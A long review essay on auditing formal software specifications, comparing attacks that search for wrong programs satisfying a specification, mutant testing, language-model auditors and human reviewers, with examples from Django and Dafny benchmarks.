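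These figures are a poor measure of the attackers' skill because they cover only the last round, after Ma and colleagues had sent back for revision every specification that an earlier attack had broken. The researchers don't report how many specifications failed in earlier rounds, but they kept the programs. The collection includes about 15,600 wrong programs that the specifications must reject, most of them attacks that once worked, and about 7,900 correct programs that the specifications must accept. Running them all took 87 hours of verifier time, while verifying the specifications took 8.4 hours.

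About a quarter of the 3,002 specifications are in structured English, which no verifier can check. For these, "no successful attack" is a weaker result because an attacker cannot show that a wrong program verifies.

### Mutants and targeted programs

Ma and colleagues also tested the formal specifications with mutants of the reference implementation. Of 25,457 mutants, the verifier rejected 25,163 and accepted 211. The reported rejection rate of 99.17 per cent excludes the other 83, all in Nagini, which apparently got no verdict. The verifier rejected every mutant for 1,996 of the 2,133 specifications tested this way.

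A specification could enter the collection if it rejected at least 80 per cent of its mutants. Ma and colleagues didn't require 100 per cent because some surviving mutants are harmless. Suppose a sorting function also counts its swaps for a log message, and the specification deliberately leaves the count out. A mutant that counts every swap twice still sorts correctly, so it should verify. A specification that rejected it would be tied to one way of writing the program.

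Nagini accounts for 177 of the 211 survivors. Its specifications describe changes to memory and often leave parts of the program unconstrained. In the two Lean-based languages, almost every operation contributes to the result, so a change is more likely to violate the postcondition.

The high rejection rate doesn't show whether mutants or targeted programs find more faults, because both sets of results come from specifications that had already been revised. But targeted programs can contain errors that mutants can't. For example, changing one operator won't produce a program that reports a refusal the database never gave. Another 116 formal specifications, including the Nagini one for the Django deletion repair, had no mutants because their reference implementations contain nothing to mutate.

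### Specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for itself

To see what an audit finds before any repairs, Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the issue and the code, and had it write a specification of the repaired behaviour and a program that satisfies it. Three language model auditors then judged each specification by five criteria, three of them from Feng and colleagues. The auditors could run programs through the verifier and test the specification's assumptions by running the real code. A specification passed only if a majority of auditors accepted it on all five criteria.

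The table shows the results for the 500 issues. A specification can fail on more than one criterion, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Leaves required behaviour out of the model | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Rejects correct behaviour | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Lets a wrong program satisfy the modelled functions | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
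| Excludes inputs that the repaired code should handle | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Makes a false assumption about existing code | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The search for wrong programs is designed to find the fault in the fourth row, which was rare. The fault in the second row was about ten times as common. On 242 of the larger issues, whose repairs are longer but whose bug reports are not, only 31.0 to 49.2 per cent of the specifications passed.

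In each of four Nagini runs, Claude's program satisfied Claude's specification for at least 499 of the 500 issues. Between 48.0 and 50.8 per cent of the specifications passed the audit, slightly more than in the table. Whether a specification passed was partly luck. Claude wrote an acceptable specification in all four runs for 118 issues and in none for 139, while the result varied for the other 243.

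Across the four runs, the auditors rejected 1,002 of 1,997 specifications. In 559 of these, the only fault was missing behaviour. All 126 specifications that a wrong program could satisfy also left out required behaviour.

The figures for wrong programs may be too low. Ma and colleagues define the criterion as requiring that no buggy program can verify, but they also describe it as a check that the specification excludes the original bug, and the auditors' explanations they print mention only that check. A specification can pass it and still accept another wrong program. For example, Claude's own specification of the Django deletion repair rejects the original bug but accepts a program that deletes nothing. More determined attackers would probably have found more such specifications.

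### Two outcomes where the task needs three

An issue with Django's date menus shows that a specification can miss required behaviour without allowing an attack. A web form can offer separate menus for the day, month and year, which Django combines into a date. According to the bug report, a visitor could crash the server by putting the year 1234567821345678 in the page's address.

Django already handled impossible dates such as 31 February. Python raises a `ValueError` for these, which Django caught before returning the numbers as text. But for a very large number Python raises an `OverflowError`, which Django didn't catch. The developers added a separate handler that returns the text "0-0-0". Claude Opus 4.8 instead extended the existing handler to catch both errors.

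| What the visitor enters | Developers' repair returns | Claude's repair returns | Result in Claude's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid date | the formatted date | the formatted date | OK |
| 31 February 2017 | "2017-2-31" | "2017-2-31" | fallback |
| 1 January 1234567821345678 | "0-0-0" | "1234567821345678-1-1" | fallback |

Claude tried the example from the bug report, saw text instead of a crash, and submitted the repair. The repair failed the hidden tests, one of which requires exactly "0-0-0". Claude had also written a specification, and Nagini had verified it on the first attempt.

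In a separate run, Claude had to write only the specification. With simpler names and without a redundant clause, it looks like this:

```
def read_date(y, m, d):
    Ensures((Result() == OK) == (date_outcome(y, m, d) == 0))
    Ensures((Result() == FALLBACK) == (date_outcome(y, m, d) != 0))
```

`date_outcome` stands for Python's date function and returns 0 for a valid date, 1 for an impossible date and 2 for a number that is too large. The specification therefore distinguishes three input cases, but the function's result has only two values.

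The specification is strong in this model's terms because it allows exactly one result for every input. A program that returns OK for the oversized year fails to verify, as does any mutant that returns a different result, but the wrong repair still satisfies the specification.

To see why, let y be the text that the real function returns, and let a(y) be the value that represents this text in the model. The verifier works only with the model, so whatever postcondition Claude writes has the form Q(x, a(y)). For the oversized year x, let g be the right text, "0-0-0", and b the wrong text, "1234567821345678-1-1". The model represents both as FALLBACK, so

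a(g) = a(b), and therefore Q(x, a(g)) = Q(x, a(b))

Every postcondition in this vocabulary accepts both texts or rejects both, so adding a clause doesn't help. An attacker who writes programs in the model can't expose the fault either, because the wrong repair and the right one are the same program in the model. Someone has to look outside the model, by running the real code or by noticing that the text never appears in the specification.

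The finished specification in the collection uses a richer model. In outline, its main clauses are:

```
def read_date(kind):
    Ensures(Implies(kind == 0, Result() == formatted_date()))
    Ensures(Implies(kind == 1, Result() == date_as_entered()))
    Ensures(Implies(kind == 2, Result() == "0-0-0"))
```

The result is now text, and each of the three cases has its own clause. Claude's repair violates the last clause. An attacker could now write that repair as a program, and the verifier would reject it.

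A model can also leave out whole functions. If a repair changes code in three places and the specification models only one, a program can pass verification and still be wrong in the other two.

Some changes can't be expressed in any of the specification languages in the study. For 22 of the 266 larger issues, Ma and colleagues could not build a formal specification that distinguishes the repaired code from the old code. Sixteen of these repairs only rename or move code. The others change how a function is called, how it stores its data, or an external side effect. The tests can detect such changes, for example by looking up a function under its new name, but a specification of the values the code computes can't.

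### Rejected specifications and failed repairs

Ma and colleagues checked whether the auditors' verdicts were related to whether the software worked, using issues for which Claude had written both a repair and a specification. A stronger model then audited the specifications without seeing the repairs or their test results. The table shows the percentage of specifications it rejected.

| | Repair passed the hidden tests | Repair failed |
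|---|---|---|
| Nagini | 58.1% | 94.9% |
| Velvet | 44.9% | 92.9% |
| Lean | 48.5% | 89.1% |
| Average | 50.5% | 92.3% |

The auditors' approval of a specification was more informative than their rejection. In the Nagini runs, 2.1 per cent of repairs failed when the auditors had accepted the specification, compared with 22.3 per cent when they had rejected it. Most repairs with a rejected specification therefore still passed.

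Missing behaviour accounted for most of the association. The odds of a failed repair were about 13 times as high when the auditors found required behaviour missing, and about six times as high when the specification rejected correct behaviour. When a wrong program could satisfy the modelled functions, the odds were 1.4 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Such loopholes may still be harmful; they were rare in this sample, and the auditors may have missed some of them.

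The association also doesn't show that bad specifications cause bad repairs. In about three quarters of the Nagini attempts, Claude edited Django or another project before any of its programs had verified, so it may have copied a mistake from the repair into the specification. Difficult issues could also cause both kinds of failure. Ma and colleagues argue against this explanation by noting that the auditors also rejected more than half of the Nagini specifications from successful repairs. That shows the audit doesn't just measure success, but difficulty could still explain part of the association.

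Writing a specification didn't improve Claude's repairs. Without one, 85.0 per cent passed the hidden tests, compared with 83.8 to 85.6 per cent when Claude had to write a specification and verify a program against it. When Claude was given a finished specification from the collection, 94.0 to 96.2 per cent passed, although part of that gain came from learning which functions to change. A finished specification gave no such advantage on the larger issues, where Claude repaired 55.8 to 59.9 per cent with one and 61.2 per cent when told only where to make the change.

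### Agreement among the auditors

Three auditors voted on each specification, and Ma and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the share of pairs of votes that agree, and C is the share that would agree if everyone voted at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

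Pairs agreed 88.6 per cent of the time on whether a specification covered the required behaviour. The votes were almost evenly split, with 51.7 per cent in favour, so chance agreement was C = 0.517² + 0.483² ≈ 0.50 and κ ≈ 0.77. Pairs agreed 93.7 per cent of the time on whether a wrong program could satisfy the modelled functions, but κ was only 0.54 because 92.6 per cent of the votes were favourable and about 86 per cent of pairs would have agreed by chance. In the later audit by the stronger model, κ for missing behaviour was 0.86.

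Auditors who agree can still be wrong, especially if they are copies of the same model and have read the same material. For example, all three judges accepted Claude's specification of the Django deletion repair, though their test was less thorough than the five-part audit.

Models can also be too strict. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) compares the verdicts of model judges with those of human experts. The experts initially disagreed about three specifications and later settled only two of these disagreements. They judged both specifications faithful, although the model judges had leaned towards the stricter view. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

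On the contest problems that Agarwal and colleagues studied, GPT-5.3-Codex approved some of its own faulty specifications and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test. Some of those 26 may have had faults that the tests missed. The model judged each specification from the problem statement and a few examples, without running a verifier, so its error rate may not apply to auditors who can test their suspicions.

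A verifier helps less with missing behaviour. In the date example, the auditors used it to confirm that a correct program passed and the original buggy one failed. They also checked the assumption about Python's date function by running the function. All three auditors accepted the specification on the other four criteria but rejected it because it didn't model the returned text. No proof could settle whether that text needed to be modelled, since that depends on what the task requires.

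### Auditing without a known repair

The auditors of the date specification had information that a developer of new software would not have. Ma and colleagues showed them the developers' repair, the names of the hidden tests and the finished specification. In their explanations, the auditors mention both "0-0-0" and the test that requires it.

This weakens one argument for the quality of the finished specifications. Ma and colleagues reason that the audit can find faults, since it rejects between a third and two thirds of the specifications that Claude wrote for itself. They conclude that the lack of findings in the finished collection must be due to the repairs. But the attackers on the finished specifications didn't see the developers' repair, and it is much easier to notice that "0-0-0" is missing if you already know it should be there.

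The same problem may affect the link between rejected specifications and failed repairs. Ma and colleagues say that the auditors in that comparison saw only the specification, the issue and a verifier, but they also say the procedure was the same as in the earlier audit, which included the known repair. If these auditors also saw the repair, the audit's design produces some of the association, because the hidden tests check for that repair's behaviour.

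A reasonable specification can also look wrong when compared with a known repair. The parts of the date bug report that Ma and colleagues quote describe the crash but not the text Django should return instead. A developer reading them could reasonably extend the existing handler, as Claude did.

In an issue from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a function returned a threshold above 1 for scores that were probabilities. The bug report suggested capping it at 1, but the developers changed the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden tests require infinity. A specification that follows the report would accept a repair that fails the tests, so the finished specification has to reveal a detail that the report doesn't contain. Ma and colleagues made exceptions of this kind for 17 of the 500 Nagini specifications, 37 in Velvet and 11 in Lean. The auditors found missing behaviour in far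 more of Claude's specifications, which suggests that unclear bug reports explain only a small part of the failures.

One kind of audit doesn't need a known repair. In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) has one model translate the specification into plain English and a separate model judge whether the translation means the same as the original requirement. The translator doesn't see the requirement, so it is less likely to add a clause that the specification is missing. To test such judges, Amster assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement, with labels from running code, proofs or the original datasets. In a third of the pairs, the formal statement is reworded without a change in meaning, so a judge can't do well just by spotting edits.

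A good translation of the date specification would be something like "if the date is invalid for any reason, return the fallback". A judge comparing this with a bug report about a crash would probably find nothing missing, because "0-0-0" came from the developers, not the report.

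## Spec-breaking compared with human review

Few specifications go through an audit like the one in *SWE-Proof*; usually a person just reads them. Goldweber and colleagues describe manual inspection as current best practice. Developers defend it by arguing that a specification is much shorter than the program and its proof, but people can miss faults in short specifications too. In January 2022, the blockchain project Notional Finance found that a verified program it had already deployed had a flaw that would have let someone spend the same money twice. Manual inspection hadn't caught that part of the specification was vacuous.

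As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that gives specifications with known faults to people who only read them and to attackers who write wrong programs that satisfy them, then counts the faults each group finds. The closest substitute compares DafnyCert's certificates with labels that people had already assigned to the same specifications.

### What human annotators passed

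For Dafny-Synthesis, human annotators judged whether each specification captured the behaviour that the task described. Silva and colleagues later produced certificates for 218 of these methods, certifying 51 specifications as weak and 167 as strong. The annotators' judgements differ from the certificates on 20 methods. In 19 of these, the annotators had marked the specification as strong although it allows more than one output. They therefore passed 19 of the 51 weak specifications, or 37 per cent. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 25 to 51 per cent.

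In the remaining case, the annotators had marked a specification as weak although it allows exactly one output. Silva and colleagues read the task and found that this output was not the intended one, so the annotators were right to fault the specification. This was the one apparent false alarm among 167 strong specifications.

DafnyCert's automatic search found certificates for 50 of the 51 weak methods. This figure is flattering, because the nine mutation operators it added were designed with this collection in mind. Eight of the 50 certificates required those operators, so without them the search would have exposed about 42 of the 51 methods (82 per cent). The annotators marked 32 of the 51 as weak (63 per cent). The search also had a verified program to start from. Its certificates define which specifications count as weak, so by this standard only the annotators could mistake a weak specification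 for a strong one.

Also, the annotators judged whether a specification matched the task, while a certificate settles whether the specification allows more than one output. If the task has only one right answer, a specification that allows several is too weak, and the annotators were wrong to label it "strong". If the task leaves something open, such as the order of the results, they may have been right to accept the specification. Silva and colleagues don't report how many of the 19 tasks have only one right answer. If nine of the 19 allowed only harmless variation, for example, the annotators would have missed 10 of 42 real faults, or 24 per cent. Some "strong" labels are clearly mistakes, like the one on Lahiri's specification for shared elements.

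Other reviewers found more problems in the same collection. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found mistakes in 10 per cent of the specifications, and say their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18 per cent. Their review may include false alarms, since they also wanted a clause fixing the length of a Dafny array, even though that length can't change.

### Labels that record a production step

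Of the 359 single-method specifications that VeriEquivBench marks as strong, 252 (70.2 per cent) are weak. This figure isn't comparable with the annotators' 37 per cent, which is a share of the weak specifications. The table gives both measures for each collection.

| | Dafny-Synthesis (human labels) | VeriEquivBench, single-method files (model-assigned labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked strong, but weak | 19 of 185 (10%) | 252 of 359 (70%) |
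| Weak, but marked strong | 19 of 51 (37%) | 252 of 1,339 (19%) |
| Strong, but marked weak | 1 of 167 (0.6%) | 88 of 195 (45%) |

The model-assigned labels look better than the human ones by the measure in the second row. The two measures give opposite rankings because 87 per cent of the VeriEquivBench specifications are weak, compared with 23 per cent in Dafny-Synthesis. When nearly all specifications are weak, a "strong" label is likely to be wrong even if most weak specifications are labelled correctly.

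A specification is labelled "strong" if it is Claude's detailed first version and "weak" if it is the version written with a verified program. These labels don't record a judgement, so neither figure measures how well a language model reads a specification. Silva and colleagues examined ten of the 88 "strong" specifications marked weak, and two of the researchers independently compared each with its task and agreed that all ten matched. In four of the ten, the "weak" specification had the same postconditions as its "strong" counterpart, and in five others the "strong" one had no postcondition.

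### One reader and 300 Lean problems

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes a more deliberate comparison, although it compares human reading with proof attempts, not with attacks. Its benchmark has 300 programming problems in Lean, each with two postconditions. One states what a right answer is, and the other expresses the same condition in a form that a computer can run on test cases. AI agents tried to prove that the two accept the same outputs for every valid input. Separately, one of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, checked every problem against its description without help from a model. An error counted only if the reviewer supplied both a corrected file and a test case that exposed the error.

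The human reviewer and the proof attempts together found 14 specification errors. The reviewer alone found nine, the proof attempts alone found two, and both found the other three. All the problems had already passed their tests and a check by language model judges.

The reviewer found 12 of the 14 known errors and the proof attempts found five, but nobody knows how many errors both missed. The proof attempts only compared two postconditions from the same automated pipeline, and in the nine cases they missed, both postconditions contained the same mistake. An attacker wouldn't be limited to that comparison and might have found a wrong program that satisfied both postconditions.

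One of the errors that the reviewer missed is hard to see because the formula looks right. It had this form:

∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B

The intended meaning is that A and B are equivalent at every position i below n, but Lean groups the formula as (i < n → A) ↔ B. When i is n or greater, the left side is automatically true, so B must be true too, which no output can satisfy. A person can miss this by reading the formula as the author intended. Trying to verify a correct program would have revealed the problem.

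*VeriContest* also used both people and automatic tests, but on different problems. Xie and colleagues could convert 854 of their 1,006 postconditions into runnable code, and tests showed that 60 of these (7.0 per cent) were too weak. Experts read the other 152 and found that 13 (8.6 per cent) were too weak. The similar rates don't show that the methods are equally good, because the experts reviewed harder problems with more complex postconditions, and it is not known what they would have found in the other 854.

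### How well people read temporal logic

Controlled experiments have the advantage that the researchers know the right answers. In the experiment that Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) describe in *STL*, 62 adults judged rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which describes what must hold during given periods of time. For each set of rules and starting position, participants had to choose one of three answers:

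- Every plan that follows the rules wins the game.
- No plan can follow the rules.
- Some plan follows the rules but loses.

The second answer corresponds to an infeasible specification, and the third to one that is too weak for its purpose. Each participant judged 30 of the 60 cases and earned money for correct answers.

On average, participants got 45 per cent right. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants were right more than half the time on the valid specifications, but less than half the time on those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An attacker instead looks for one plan that follows the rules and loses.

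People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation between familiarity and score was only 0.28. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between rules presented as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, although participants preferred the English. Most participants had no training in formal methods, so the 45 per cent figure doesn't measure how well a specialist reviews a Dafny postcondition.

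In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people who had studied linear temporal logic, a related language for describing sequences of moments. Their three surveys covered 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 further students. The three groups got 23, 15 and 24 per cent of answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and 47, 28 and 47 per cent wrong when translating English into formulas.

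The most common writing mistake was leaving out "always" or an equivalent symbol, which makes a formula too weak because in this logic it then applies only to the first moment. Some participants also read an "always" into formulas that didn't have one. One of the test formulas means "if the red light is on now, it will be on three steps from now". A controller that leaves the light off at the first moment satisfies this formula whatever it does afterwards. A reader who thinks the formula applies at every moment won't notice that, so a reviewer who shares the writer's misconception can miss the omission.

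### Programmers judging Python postconditions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a reading task closer to ordinary software work in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge postconditions that language models had written for short functions. The programmers recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct postconditions but only 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

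The study counts a postcondition as incorrect only if it is too strong, meaning that it rejects a right output, so this rate does not measure how often people spot weak specifications. One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The postcondition that the study labels correct requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats, so it accepts the empty list, as Lahiri's example did. In the study, 92 per cent of participants called this postcondition correct, which was scored as the right answer.

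The incorrect postcondition for the same function rejects the right answer when a shared element appears twice in the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function returns [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1]. Only 10 per cent of participants noticed that something was wrong.

Participants also rated how completely each postcondition described its function, which is closer to judging whether a specification is too weak. For the correct postconditions, Kaufman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between these ratings and the share of faulty programs that each postcondition rejected. They conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but a correlation this low is of little use for deciding whether a particular specification is missing a clause.

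English comments didn't help overall. Even comments that matched the postcondition exactly made no significant difference compared with no comment. When a comment left out part of the postcondition, accuracy was lower than with an exact comment, but confidence was higher than with no comment. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

### Faults that only one method can find

A search for wrong programs can't detect a precondition that allows too many inputs. Suppose the intended precondition is P, but the specification uses a looser one, P′, that also allows some invalid inputs. Any program that satisfies the specification for every input allowed by P′ also satisfies it for every input allowed by P. Loosening the precondition therefore makes the specification harder to satisfy and can't let in a new wrong program.

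People can find such mistakes by comparing the precondition with the task. In a second review, Wang and colleagues had two people check 100 specifications that their trained models had written and that had passed the automatic checks. The reviewers found errors in ten, all of which lacked input conditions, such as a limit on the values or a required time format. Random tests against a reference had missed these errors because they rarely included inputs that only the missing condition would exclude.

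Such an omission can make a specification useless in practice. Agarwal and colleagues describe a contest problem in which all the given rectangles, except possibly one, are guaranteed to share a common point. Two models left this guarantee out of the precondition, so nobody could prove that a correct program met their specifications.

A reader can also notice that a specification is about the wrong thing, as the auditors did with the missing text in Django's date menus. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026), a newsletter article by a specialist in formal specification, gives another example. An AI-written model of a security tool defines data as importable if the policy permits unsigned data or the data is signed. The model then checks that signed data may be imported, and that unsigned data may not be imported if the policy forbids it. Both statements follow from the definition,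 so the checks don't show whether the tool is secure. There is no separate program to attack here, but an experienced reader recognises the pattern at once.

A human reviewer has to imagine what a specification allows, while an attacker looking for wrong programs that satisfy it can test each idea with the verifier. The verifier applies the formula exactly as written, including any misplaced bracket or missing "always". If it accepts a wrong program, anyone can repeat the check, whereas a reviewer's approval leaves nothing comparable to recheck. Failing to find a fault by either method doesn't show that the specification has none. Feng and Sergey's tests, for example, found faults in about 10 per cent of the benchmark specifications they examined, although people had already curated them.

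### Reviewing witnesses instead of formulas

Since people are poor at judging formulas, one proposal is to show them witnesses instead. For DafnyCert's ladder problem, the reviewer would only have to decide whether adding no rungs is acceptable when the single existing rung is at height 463 and the maximum step is 1. The reviewer wouldn't need to know Dafny or consider every possible input.

No experiment appears to have tested this directly, but some of the evidence supports it. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions. The programmers judged a postcondition wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of these they used an example on which it failed. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. People can evidently reason with counterexamples, but they may not look for one if the formula seems right. An attacker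 could supply a counterexample before the reviewer has formed an opinion.

Concrete inputs may also help reviewers agree. In Wang and colleagues' study, the two reviewers both judged 20 of the 100 specifications and agreed on all of them, including two with errors. Each error came with an input that the precondition wrongly allowed. This evidence is weak because the sample is small and both reviewers had to read the specifications to find the inputs.

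A wrong program is harder to judge without an input that exposes the error, as Amaral and colleagues found with MutDafny's surviving mutants. A DafnyCert certificate supplies that input, but nobody has measured how much faster or more accurate this makes reviewers.

Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to a specification, though they haven't tested this either. They also reanalysed answers from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. Those participants did better than the ones judging capture-the-flag rules, who had to consider every possible plan. But they had more training and only two answers to choose from, so the difference may have little to do with examples. Their task also differed from reviewing a witness, where a verifier can check the run against the formula and the person only has to judge whether the behaviour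 is acceptable.

That judgement can still be difficult. IronFleet's developers saw a program that could carry out the same request twice, and didn't consider it a bug in the specification. A reviewer who sees two customers named Smith in a different order has to know whether the order matters. Reviewers who tend to approve formulas may also tend to approve witnesses, since they can dismiss an odd output as a case that will never come up.

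DafnyCert's collection would be a good starting point for a trial. One group could read each task and its specification, while another saw the task, an input and the two outputs. Both would decide whether the specification was too weak. The trial would need cases where the outputs differed harmlessly as well as real faults, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by calling every specification too weak. It would also need faulty specifications for which the search had found nothing, so that the second group's score counted the faults the search missed.

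Those cases limit what witness review can achieve. Someone who reviews only witnesses depends on the attacker to find the faults. With Claude's specification of the date menus, no program in the model could show that the returned text was wrong, so the reviewer would have had no witness to review.
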